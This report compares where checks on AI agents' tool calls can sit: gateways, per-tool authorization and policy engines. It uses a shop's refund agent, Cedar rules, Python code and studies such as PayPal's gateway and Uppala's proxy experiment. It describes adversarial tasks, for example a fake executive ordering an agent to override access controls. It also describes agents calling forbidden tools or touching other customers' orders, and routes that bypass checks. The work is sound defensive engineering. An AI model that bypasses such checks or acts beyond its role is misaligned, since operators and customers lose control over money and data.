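# Where to check what AI agents do: gateways, per-tool checks and policy engines compared

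## Agents, tool calls and the places a check can sit

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. It acts through tools, which are functions that look up a record, send a message, move money or run code. An organisation that deploys an agent must decide which actions to allow, and then where in its systems to put the software that checks them.

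That software usually takes one of three forms. A gateway is a shared proxy between agents and their tools that checks the calls passing through it. A per-tool check is an authorization check in the tool's own code or in a component that serves only that tool. A policy engine is a separate component that evaluates written rules on request and returns a verdict, which the requesting component must enforce. The designs differ in how easily an action can bypass them, what breaks when they fail, how much delay they add, how much they make teams and systems depend on one another, and what records they produce.

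Much of the experience with such designs comes from ordinary business software, so this report uses some of its terms. An API gateway is a server that authenticates, limits and routes requests to a company's programming interfaces before they reach the services behind it. A service mesh does similar work for traffic between those services. A small proxy, called a sidecar, runs beside each service instance and carries its traffic, and a central component configures all the sidecars. Zero trust is an approach to security in which every request, even one from inside the company's own network, has to pass a check on who is making it and what they may do.

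### How an agent acts

A language model produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other software runs the tools, in a cycle that looks much the same across vendors.

The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends that request to a tool server, a program that offers tools to agents. The tool server runs the function and returns the result. The harness then adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. Bolin (2026),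 in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message.

Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting language-model applications with outside data sources and tools (Model Context Protocol, *Specification*, 2025). It fixes the format of the messages, so a company can write a tool server once and use it with any agent application that supports MCP. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In July 2026, the MCP project reported that its main development kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

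### One refund, several places to stop it

Take a customer-support agent at an online shop. It can read orders, issue refunds, send email and run scripts. The shop lets it refund up to 200 pounds per order without a human's approval, and only on orders that belong to the customer in the conversation. A customer writes that the coffee machine on order 4417 arrived broken. The model calls the tool that reads orders, receives the details, and then emits a request for a refund of 180 pounds. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, leaving out some metadata that every request carries, the call looks like this:

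```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_pence": 18000 }
  }
}
```

Several pieces of software sit between this text and any movement of money, and each can include a check. The harness can hold the call before sending it, perhaps to ask a human. A gateway on the network path can block it. The tool server, or the payment system behind it, can refuse to execute the call.

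MCP's documents assign duties at more than one of these places. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host, the application that contains the harness, responsible for enforcing security policies and consent requirements. Under the rules for tools, servers must implement access controls, and the agent's side should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. Since the July 2026 revision, every HTTP request carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize on that name without parsing the message body. When Model Context Protocol (2026) published the release candidate in May, it explained that a server must also reject a request whose header and body disagree. If the server follows this rule, a caller cannot get a refund past the gateway by labeling it as an order lookup.

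The header for this call would contain "issue_refund" but, by default, not the amount of 180 pounds. A proxy that reads only headers could then distinguish a refund from an order lookup, but not a small refund from a very large one. A tool's author can mark an argument to be copied into a header too, provided it is a string, a boolean or an integer, which is one reason to express the amount in whole pence.

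The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is not itself a check. Its 2025 text states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves that work to the people who build hosts and servers. A shop could run the refund tool over valid MCP messages with no limit on refunds.

Some tools run where the harness cannot intervene. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution for its models on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the customer's application receives the response. The application can leave such a tool disabled, but once it enables the tool, it cannot inspect and stop individual calls.

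A refusal does not end the agent's loop. Under the MCP rules, a tool server reports a breach of business logic as an ordinary result with an error flag, and the client should pass that error to the model so that it can adjust and retry. This helps when the model has got an order number wrong, but after a refused refund of 300 pounds, the model may also try two refunds of 150 pounds each. A check that tests only the amount of each call will pass both. Because the shop's limit is per order, the check needs the running total of refunds for that order.

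### Four functions, each central or distributed

Checking the refund involves four jobs. Somebody writes the rule that sets the limit at 200 pounds. A component called the decision point compares the call with the rule to work out whether the refund is allowed. An enforcement point then lets the call through or stops it. Finally, some component records what happened, so that the shop can later find out who refunded what and under which rule.

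Deciding whether to allow a tool call and enforcing that decision are separate steps, though a single line of code often does both. Different components can also handle them. In Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a proxy of this kind, a separate policy engine makes decisions that feed the gateway's allow and deny lists, and the gateway blocks calls based on those decisions.

The other functions can be placed just as freely. Suppose the shop puts an enforcement point in the refund tool's own code. The 200-pound limit can still come from the team that maintains the tool, or from a company-wide rule file that the finance department owns. The code can check the refund against the limit itself or send the question to a policy engine. The record can go into a file on the tool's own server or into one log for the whole company. Each choice makes one function central or leaves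 it distributed, independently of the others. A gateway allows the same mixing, since a single proxy can load separate rule files from a dozen tool teams.

So asking whether a company's controls on its agents are "centralized" or "distributed" has no single answer. It is four questions, with sixteen possible combinations of answers, and the designs with familiar names are the combinations that engineers build most often:

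| Design | Writing the rules | Deciding | Enforcing | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Central | Central, in the gateway | Central, in the gateway | Central |
| Per-tool checks | Each tool's team | In each tool | In each tool | In each tool, sometimes with copies to a central log |
| Policy engine | Usually central, though teams can own parts | Central, in the engine | In whatever components consult the engine | Verdicts in the engine, outcomes in the components that consult it |
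| Central rules with local proxies | Central | In each proxy | In each proxy | In each proxy, usually with central collection |

The entries describe typical arrangements, and real systems differ from them. The policy engine row can vary the most, because an engine's decisions aren't enforced in any fixed place. If the refund tool never queries the engine, the engine's rules have no effect on refunds.

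### What a check has to satisfy

Computer scientists worked out what to demand of an enforcement mechanism long before there were agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, was writing for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. His panel assumed that some of those people would be hostile and able to run programs of their own. Its answer was the reference monitor, the notion that every reference by any program to any other program, data or device must pass a comparison with a list of what that user may do. A mechanism that implements the idea has to meet three requirements:

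- It must always be invoked.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing, and the testers must be able to assure themselves that they have covered everything.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which looks like a reference monitor. But to read from or write to a device, a program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the mechanism was not always invoked. If the supervisor is counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. The system was also open to tampering, as several teams had already shown by breaking into it in penetration exercises.

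Anderson argued that if a company exempts a program from the check, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and has to be tamper-proof and testable too. Much the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose the shop checks every refund at a gateway, but the support agent's script tool can run scripts that reach the payment system directly, using credentials stored on the same machine. The agent can then issue a refund from a script without the call reaching the gateway. This is a bypass, an action that takes effect without crossing any enforcement point, whether or not anybody intended it. The shop must either close that route or verify the script tool, including everything a script might do.

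In 1975, three years after Anderson's report, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave the requirement that a check always run a name still in use, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The requirement covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The paper concludes that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Identifying the source is awkward when an agent acts for a customer under the shop's credentials. Remembered results can also become wrong. If a gateway stores its decision that the agent may refund order 4417, and a member of staff then refunds that order by hand, the stored decision is wrong until something updates it.

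These texts do not agree on where the check should go. Anderson's plan called for security functions "centralized in one or a few program modules", because cleared staff had to build those modules under supervision and could not do so for a whole operating system. That favours a gateway or a policy engine. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protection mechanisms small and simple, but they advised designers to minimize any mechanism that all users share and depend on, since a mistake in it harms everyone and every user has to be satisfied with it. They recommended putting a function in a library that each user can replace rather than in the shared supervisor. Following that advice would mean giving the refund tool its own check. How much each argument matters for agents depends on how often shared checkpoints fail and how often separate teams get their checks wrong, and those rates cannot be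 worked out from the principles alone.

Anderson's tests do rule out relying on a limit written into the prompt. A shop can put "never refund more than 200 pounds" among the agent's standing instructions, which makes an excessive refund less likely. But the instruction doesn't intercept tool calls. Models sometimes disobey instructions, and if one requests a refund of 1,800 pounds, a harness with no other check will dispatch the request. The instruction also fails Anderson's test on tampering, because the customer's email enters the model as text alongside it and may contain instructions of its own. Nor can anyone test a large language model completely. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) therefore builds a reference monitor for tool calls in which explicit rules compute every verdict and the model being checked plays no part in the decision.

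Codex separates instruction from enforcement. As Bolin describes it, the harness adds a message to the prompt explaining the sandbox, which controls which files a command may touch and whether it may use the network. The sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits, so a refund tool connected through MCP would get no protection from the sandbox, whatever the prompt contained. The message is still useful because a model with an accurate account of the limits should waste fewer calls on actions the sandbox will block.

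## The gateway as one checkpoint in front of every tool

A shared proxy counts as a gateway only if it reads each call in enough detail to apply a rule and can block the call. Routers and content filters can sit at the same point in the network, and one product may do all three jobs, so it helps to distinguish them.

A router picks a destination for a message without deciding whether the message may go there. Ordinary HTTP proxies route requests by their path and headers. Jausovec (2026) points out in *7 practical MCP policies with agentgateway* that this is not enough for MCP, where requests to list tools, call a tool or read a document all go to one address, with the details in the body. The July 2026 revision of MCP put the tool's name in a header, but clients on older versions still send it only in the body. Agentgateway, an open-source gateway hosted by the Agentic AI Foundation, parses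 the MCP message itself, so its rules can name individual tools.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for running agents, can act as a gateway or as little more than a router. AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* distinguishes MCP targets from HTTP targets. The gateway merges the tools of MCP targets and presents them as one MCP server. It sends traffic directly to HTTP targets without merging or translating anything.

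AgentCore can also run a content filter at the gateway to estimate whether text is harmful or sensitive. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes a setup in which the filter returns scores between 0 and 1 and a policy compares them with thresholds. These scores can't replace a rule on refunds. A good filter would pass a polite request to refund 1,800 pounds because the text contains nothing harmful, even though the amount is nine times the shop's limit.

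### The refund's path through the gateway

When the support agent's model requests the refund of 180 pounds on order 4417, the harness sends the call to the gateway's address instead of the refund tool's. The gateway first authenticates the caller. In agentgateway, the caller presents a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the holder is, and by default a request without a valid token gets an "unauthorized" error. AgentCore accepts OAuth tokens or AWS's own signed requests. It also has a setting with no authorization, which AWS intends for development and testing.

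The gateway then parses the call to find the tool's name and arguments, and matches them against its rules. AWS added this step to AgentCore as a finished feature in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a policy engine stores the rules, and the gateway intercepts each call and evaluates it against them, outside the agent's own code. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language. Adapted from AWS's own refund example, the shop's rule might look like this:

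```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-agent" &&
  context.input.amount_pence <= 20000
};
```

The first three conditions specify the kind of caller, the tool and the gateway. The rest require the caller's token to carry the role of support agent and the amount to be at most 20,000 pence (200 pounds), so the refund of 180 pounds matches and a refund of 1,800 does not. Boundaries need care because a mistake in a gateway rule affects every agent at once. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement is for refunds of "$500 or less", but the sample rule tests for an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

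A missing rule has opposite effects in the two products. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit". In agentgateway, a configuration with no rules lets every call through. If it contains only deny rules, every tool they don't name stays open, including tools the server's owner adds later. Once it contains an allow rule, agentgateway refuses calls by default. Jausovec therefore recommends a list of allowed tools when the set of tools changes often or belongs to somebody else.

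The products also differ in what their rules can test. agentgateway's *MCP authorization* lists the tool's name, the server behind it and the contents of the caller's token as available during authorization. The arguments become available only after the call completes, for use in logs. If the shop let the support agent use the refund tool, the built-in rules could not stop a refund of 1,800 pounds, and the shop could only find it in the log afterwards. Stopping it would require an external processor, a separate service to which agentgateway sends the whole call before forwarding it. The processor can reject the call, change its arguments or remove secrets from the result. The shop must also choose whether to block calls or let them through when the processor is down. Jausovec advises blocking them if the processor handles authorization, and letting them through only where keeping the tools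 available matters more than the check.

Even if the gateway has the refund amount, it needs a record of earlier refunds to catch two 150-pound refunds on one order. AgentCore can keep one. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count earlier actions, add up their amounts or require prior approval. For example, a rule can permit a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same sale within the last hour. Such a rule could refuse the second 150-pound refund in a conversation. But the history covers only one session, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and no condition can cover more than the past 24 hours. If the shop opens a new session for each conversation, the history will not include the first refund when a customer returns later the same day.

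If the rules permit the call, the gateway replaces the agent's token, which is meant for the gateway, with a credential that the payment system accepts. The gateway holds that credential. AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* describes a setup in which agents never have direct access to long-term secrets. In agentgateway, an administrator can attach a credential to one target server, and the gateway never forwards it to the others. AWS also offers token passthrough, in which the gateway validates the caller's token and passes it on unchanged. This is simpler, but the agent then holds a token that the tool itself accepts, so if the network lets the agent reach the tool directly, it can bypass the gateway.

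Finally, the gateway forwards the call, translating it first if the tool is an ordinary web service, and records what happened. Refusals follow the usual MCP pattern: AgentCore returns a result with the error flag set and text saying that no policy permitted the call. Both products can run at first without enforcing their rules. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* offers a mode for testing rules on live traffic, which logs the verdicts but doesn't block any calls.

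### Hiding a tool and refusing a call

A gateway can hide some tools from the model by removing them from the list the harness requests, and it can separately refuse calls when they arrive.

Hiding a tool keeps its name and description out of the model's context, so the model has less to process and is unlikely to call a tool it doesn't need. Hiding is not a security boundary, because a caller can still call a hidden tool. The model may have the name from earlier, or get it from a customer's email. Jausovec shows agentgateway checking again when the call arrives and refusing a hand-written call to a hidden tool. He suggests testing both controls after any change to the rules or tools by listing the tools, calling an allowed one and trying a hidden one directly.

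Hiding tools also can't enforce the shop's refund limit, because there is no amount to check when the gateway lists the tools. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* describes a gateway that lists a tool if any call to it could be permitted in some circumstances. The support agent therefore sees the refund tool, and the gateway checks the arguments of each refund call. An agent that isn't allowed to make any refunds would not see the tool.

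### What the MCP proxy experiment measured

Hiding tools takes effort. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested whether a clear instruction to the model would work as well, using a registry of 507 tools modelled on real services such as Stripe and GitHub. Each tool was labelled with its area, such as payments or analytics, and each agent's role gave it access to only some areas.

Uppala wrote 200 adversarial tasks that try to get an agent to use a tool outside its role. A quarter ask for the forbidden operation outright, a quarter imply it, a quarter claim special authority and a quarter add it to an innocent request. In one task, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and process an urgent refund of $5,000. The model received between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some not, and had to call one. It ran at temperature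 0, which makes a model's choices close to repeatable.

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In one, the model had all the tools and no guidance. In another, it had the same tools and a prompt that named each permitted tool and forbade the rest. In the last, a proxy removed the forbidden tools before the model received the list. The figures give the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool:

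| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, prompt with permitted list | Proxy filters the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Nobody had told the models in the left-hand column which tools were forbidden, so the rates of 48.5 to 68.5% mostly reflect how well the tasks made a forbidden tool the obvious choice, not disobedience. (The paper's abstract attributes these rates to models under explicit instruction, which its own results contradict.) The middle column tests prompting. It uses the strongest prompt that Uppala tried, which still left up to 37% of adversarial attempts unblocked. The models also failed on different kinds of task. With this prompt, Qwen chose a forbidden tool in 58% of the tasks that only implied the operation, while Haiku's highest rate was 22%, on claims of authority.

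The zeros are true "by construction", as Uppala writes. A model choosing from a list cannot choose a tool that isn't on it, so the last column confirms the logic of the design but gives no evidence of how well the proxy would work in real use. The proxy also checks each call as it arrives, to catch tool names that a model invents or an attacker plants, but the measured rates come from filtering the list.

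Forcing a tool call matters too, because a real agent can decline to make one. Uppala also tested the models on 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy, this time letting them answer without calling a tool. With the prompt alone, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases. A company using that model and prompt would face a much smaller risk than 11.5% suggests, at least on requests like these. Llama made no call in only 13% of cases with the prompt and 29% with the proxy. In the other 71% of proxy cases, it called a tool even though none on its list could satisfy the request. The proxy keeps an agent from using forbidden tools but does not stop it from misusing permitted ones.

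The same test included 140 legitimate requests, and filtering had no consistent effect on how often the models succeeded at them. Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku's was low and nearly the same in both conditions, at 19.3% and 18.6%. The proxy did not deny any permitted call that a model attempted.

Uppala states a narrow threat model, which assumes that the issuer of the agents' tokens is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the tool registry. Under those assumptions, the proxy defends against an agent with a valid identity choosing a tool outside its role, whether because of a misleading request, planted instructions or a failure to follow the prompt. It does not defend against a stolen signing key, malicious tool descriptions, or an agent that passes work to another agent with broader permissions.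 Its rules grant access by area and set no limits on amounts, so an agent with access to payments could refund any sum. Two of the models are small and open-weight, and newer models may follow the prompt more often, but even a model with a perfect score on 200 tasks could fail on the next.

### PayPal's production gateway

Uppala's proxy ran on one machine with synthetic requests. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a gateway under heavy use, PayPal's Cosmos LLM Gateway. Cosmos governs calls to language models, so it is evidence about gateways in general and only indirectly about tool calls. A companion system, the MCP Hub, governs which tools PayPal's agents may reach, and PayPal is still working on bringing tool calls through the same entry point as model calls.

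PayPal built its gateway because each application had been dealing with model vendors separately. Vendor keys were spread across applications, nobody could enforce a company-wide budget, and every team logged and protected data in its own way. By September 2026, more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses relied on the gateway, which handled millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

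PayPal's central design choice is to split the work between a separate control service and the proxy itself, which is Envoy, a widely used open-source program. The control service decides whether to allow a request, which takes outside information such as the caller's identity, position in the company and spending so far, and the vendor credential. A small sandboxed module inside Envoy translates between vendors' message formats and counts tokens. These tasks need no outside information, but they have to happen for every fragment of a response as the model produces it. One response can contain thousands of fragments, and a network round trip for each would be slow. By default, no part of the response text waits for an outside service, unless data-protection rules require restoring masked values in the answer.

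A model call follows nearly the same path as the refund. Envoy holds the request and sends it to the control service because the model's name is in the body. The control service authenticates the caller, looks up the model, checks access, obtains the vendor's credential, applies spending and rate limits, and returns the request for translation and forwarding. The gateway gathers the facts, a separate policy engine called Open Policy Agent evaluates the rules, and the gateway enforces the decision. A caller who requests a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as one who requests a model that doesn't exist, and PayPal logs the real reason internally.

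When the response ends, the control service calculates its cost and adds it to the caller's running total. PayPal keeps these totals by person, model and calendar window, so starting a new session does not reset them. To enforce its refund limit, the shop would need to keep similar running totals by order.

Sasidharan and colleagues decided in advance how each failure should affect a request:

| Failure | Result |
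|---|---|
| Control service unavailable | The gateway rejects the request |
| Error while evaluating access policy | Denial |
| Error while evaluating spending policy | Denial if limits are in force, a log entry if they are on trial |
| Data-protection check cannot finish | The gateway does not send the request |
| Invalid model registry or policy at start-up | The process does not start |
| New set of policies fails to load | The last good set stays in force |
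| Metrics service unavailable | Traffic continues |
| Caller disconnects mid-response | The proxy still writes a usage record |

The gateway blocks a request if access control or data protection fails, but lets it through if only measurement fails. When a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good set of policies. This avoids an outage, but if the failed update was meant to withdraw someone's access, that person keeps it until a later update loads. PayPal's interface shows administrators both the saved version and the version in force, so they can see when the two differ. New spending limits run in a trial mode first, so that a faulty rule doesn't cut off the whole company.

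At first, the gateway's control service put usage events in a queue in memory. Events were lost without warning when the queue filled up, retries ran out, the service shut down or a caller disconnected early. PayPal moved the record to Envoy's access log, which Envoy writes for every request, including those that the gateway rejects and those that arrive while the control service is down. Envoy can still lose a few seconds of entries if it crashes. The control service supplies the caller's identity and the cost as extra fields, but Envoy silently discards such fields unless its configuration lists them, a problem found only by testing against a real copy of Envoy.

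PayPal measured the gateway's median overhead at 4 milliseconds, and 11 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Two small instances handled more than 2,200 requests a second during the test with no failed requests, and PayPal did not test higher loads. The benchmark covered authentication, looking up the model, obtaining the credential and rewriting the request, but no work on the response, such as translating the streamed text. A synthetic service with a fixed delay stood in for the model vendor, and the simulated users shared one credential, so the gateway could authenticate them from memory. The policies and features enabled for a real workload would add to the overhead.

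The paper reports availability of 99.999%, which would mean about five minutes of downtime a year. This is PayPal's own figure from one point in time, and the company does not commit to maintaining it. To support this availability, PayPal gives each proxy it replaces up to an hour to finish its voice calls, which can last half an hour. It deployed new versions more than ten times during live voice traffic without dropping a call.

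Retrying a failed tool call would usually be riskier than retrying a failed model call. When a connection to a model fails, PayPal's gateway can retry once at another endpoint, and the worst result is usually a wasted answer. If a gateway retried a refund after losing the connection, the customer might get the money twice, unless the refund tool recognizes duplicates.

### The premises behind a gateway

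A gateway is attractive because one team can write the 200-pound rule once and have it apply to every agent. This works only if every action passes through the gateway, the gateway has enough information to decide, and it stays up and uncorrupted. The design does not guarantee any of these conditions, so a company needs evidence that each one holds in its own systems.

An agent can bypass the gateway if it has another route to a tool. Uppala's zero applies only to tools that the agent can't reach except through the proxy. PayPal claims a single entry point only for "governed" traffic, and the paper doesn't count any model calls that go another way. The shop would still have to close the route through its script tool. Requests that do go through the gateway may also go unchecked. AgentCore applies policy to MCP tools but always allows MCP resources, the documents and data that a server offers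 for reading. If the shop offered its customer records as resources, an authenticated agent could read them through the gateway with no policy applied.

The gateway can also lack the information it needs to judge a call, which is harder to notice. The amount is missing from agentgateway's built-in rules, and AgentCore's running totals cover only a single session. In other cases the gateway has the information but interprets it differently from the tool. Guan (2026) found in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* that when a request was too long for agentgateway's buffer, older versions applied their rules to the first part and then forwarded the whole request. In version 1.4.0, a rule that needs the full text fails if the text doesn't fit. But a deny rule that fails still doesn't block the call, so a shop that relied on one would have to rewrite it as a condition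 that every call must meet. Guan also recounts another researcher's test of four gateways that translate tool calls into ordinary web requests. All four let arguments alter parts of the request that they should not have been able to change.

PayPal's figures show that one large company with a dedicated platform team can keep a gateway running, but they are weak evidence that a small shop with one engineer could. The gateway's own code also needs continuing repairs. Guan found that older versions of agentgateway could apply one route's permissive rules to a connection that belonged to a restricted route. The project rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that centralizing access "concentrates risk", since their gateway handles credentials for every provider. The shop's gateway would hold the credential for the payment system, so anyone who took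 control of the gateway could issue refunds of any size.

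## Checks built into each tool

A per-tool check sits in or beside the tool it protects, so it can use the tool's records to decide. The refund service, for example, already holds facts about the order that the gateway often lacks. The check belongs in the service that moves the money, because if the shop puts it in a thin tool server in front of that service, a script that calls the service directly would bypass it.

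When the request to refund 180 pounds on order 4417 arrives, the service needs to know which customer the agent is serving. The call contains an order number and an amount, but no customer. The shop could add the customer's number as an argument, but the model would then fill it in, and a cleverly written email could lead it to fill in somebody else's. It is safer to take the identity from a signed token that the harness attaches after the customer logs in. The service then looks up the order and applies the shop's rules, roughly like this:

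```python
def issue_refund(caller, order_id, amount_pence):
    with database.transaction():
        order = database.lock_order(order_id)
        if order.customer_id != caller.customer_id:
            return refuse("no such order")
        total = order.refunded_pence + amount_pence
        if total > order.paid_pence:
            return refuse("more than the customer paid")
        if total > 20000:
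            return refuse("needs a human's approval")
        database.reserve_refund(order, amount_pence)
    payments.send_refund(order, amount_pence)
```

The refund goes through because the order belongs to this customer, who paid 180 pounds and has had nothing back. If an agent tries to make two refunds of 150 pounds on an order worth 300, the service refuses the second because it would bring the total to 300. This applies whether the second request comes a minute or a month later, and whichever agent sends it. Refunds that staff make by hand through the same service also count toward the total.

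The lock stops two simultaneous requests from both reading the old total. The reservation counts the refund against the limit before any money moves, so a lost connection doesn't free the allowance for another attempt. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules. It similarly records each permitted call before the tool runs, so an agent can't repeat a one-time operation while its outcome is unknown.

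### Permission checks in the harness

Many harnesses check a tool call just before sending it, and such checks are hard to classify. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness for agents that work on a user's own computer. The harness decides whether to carry out each action the model proposes, using permission modes, which set how much the agent may do, and user confirmation. Other harnesses offer hooks, which run the company's own code before or after a tool call and can block it. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent writes code that calls its tools, and the harness scans that code before running it. If the code calls a tool on the sensitive list, the harness waits for approval.

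All of an agent's calls pass through one dispatcher, so this kind of check is central within that agent. It is distributed across a company with 40 agents, because each agent has its own copy, and different teams may configure the copies differently and update them at different times.

Whether a check is per-tool or per-agent depends on which callers it covers. A check in the refund service is per-tool because it covers everyone who asks for a refund, including other agents and the staff website. A check in the support agent's harness covers all of that agent's tools, but a second agent with its own harness can call the refund service without going through it. The harness check is therefore per-agent, even if it examines only refunds, and a company that relies on it to protect refunds has to install it in every agent that can issue one.

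Unlike the refund service, the harness has access to the conversation, so it can check that the customer agreed to a refund instead of a replacement. The order database does not record that agreement.

### A valid caller and somebody else's order

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4471, which belongs to another customer. The gateway rule in the previous section would allow the call, because the token is valid, the role has access to the refund tool and the amount is below 200 pounds.

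Security engineers call this flaw broken object-level authorization. The system checks who the caller is and which functions they may use, but not whether they may use them on this object. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a caller who is entitled to one shop's financial data and replaces "shop1" in the address with "shop2". It advises checking every request and, wherever possible, taking IDs from the session rather than from the client.

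OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, drew up a separate list for programming interfaces in 2019 as their use grew, according to ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*. Broken object-level authorization topped both that list and the 2023 edition. *Authorization still tops OWASP top 10 API Security risks for 2023* quotes OWASP's advice to consider a check in every function that uses an ID from the user to reach data. NHIMG, a security training site, says teams overlook the flaw because the session is real, the traffic looks valid and the request often follows an ordinary business flow.

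Agents make such calls even when nobody is attacking them. Sankar and colleagues ran five open-weight models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company under a written policy. Their checker stopped 1,702 calls in 2,780 conversations, and 268 of those calls targeted something the customer did not own. The models are small by current standards and the count includes repeated attempts, so the rate for a leading model may be much lower. A gateway without ownership data would have had no grounds to stop any of the 268, and to get that data it would have to query the order database or keep a copy of it.

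The refund service has access to the order, which is a strong reason to check refunds there. But this design works only if every tool that can do harm has a correct check and no rule depends on facts that only other tools have. The evidence on the first condition is discouraging.

### How often the check is missing

The largest body of data comes from ordinary web software. The 2025 edition of OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* ranks broken access control first. Security companies and other contributors supplied results for more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, they reported how many applications they had tested and how many had at least one instance. OWASP reports that on average 3.73% of the applications had one or more of the 40 weaknesses in the category.

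Two other accounts of the list, Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* and a blog post with the same title as OWASP's list, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), repeat a statement that 100% of tested applications had some form of broken access control. The blog post's own statistics suggest a mix-up. They give 100% as the highest coverage, which is the share of applications that contributors tested for a weakness, not the share that had it. The highest rate they give for a single weakness is 20.15%. So 3.73% looks like an average across weakness types, and the share of applications with at least one of them could be much higher.

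Neither figure measures how often developers forget an ownership check. The category also includes flaws such as request forgery, and NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) traces how OWASP merged direct access to other people's objects into it. OWASP also warns that its data mostly covers what the industry can test automatically. An automated scanner can't determine who should own order 4417, so the data probably undercounts missing ownership checks. The data does show that access-control failures remain common after two decades of warnings.

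One forgotten endpoint can be enough to cause a large breach. *Broken Access Control*, a training page, describes the 2022 breach at the Australian telecoms company Optus, in which an attacker obtained 9.8 million customer records. The programming interface required no login and was open to the internet on an inactive subdomain for more than three months. The record IDs ran in sequence, so a script could step through them. This failure was more basic than a missing ownership check, but it occurred where critics of per-tool checks expect failures, at an endpoint nobody was looking after. The developer guide *OWASP API Security Top 10* attributes many such flaws to "authorization fatigue", the effort of writing correct checks for dozens or hundreds of endpoints.

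Tools built for agents have the same problem. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers. The researchers' program traced the path from each tool call to any sensitive operation, such as running a command or writing a file, and looked for an authorization check along the way. When the code was unclear, the program called the tool and recorded whether the call succeeded. It flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. Some had no check, while others authorized one caller, stored the result and then accepted calls from anyone. With a refund tool on such a server, for example, a manager's authorization in the morning would let any program on the network use the tool that afternoon.

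In the researchers' own validation, the program had false-negative rates of 7.7 to 9.9% and false-positive rates of 4.2 to 4.8% for authorization, which are too small to overturn the result. The choice of servers matters more, because about 85% of the projects had no more than 50 GitHub stars and some of the servers run locally for one user, where a missing check exposes less. The 87 popular projects examined separately, each with over 1,000 stars, are closer to what a company might install. Eight of them had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

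Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, and that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. Some of these may be public on purpose. MCP requires access controls for tools, but its section on authorization is optional, so a server that lets anyone connect can still conform to that section. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) traces many failures to missing validation in the server and to policies that developers wrote into a tool's description. These policies have no more force than a prompt, because only the model reads them.

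These studies mostly count missing or outdated authorization rather than missing ownership checks, but a tool that cannot identify its caller cannot check ownership either. Even if a good team has a 95% chance of getting each tool's check right, the probability that it gets all the checks right across 20 tools is only 36%, assuming the chances are independent.

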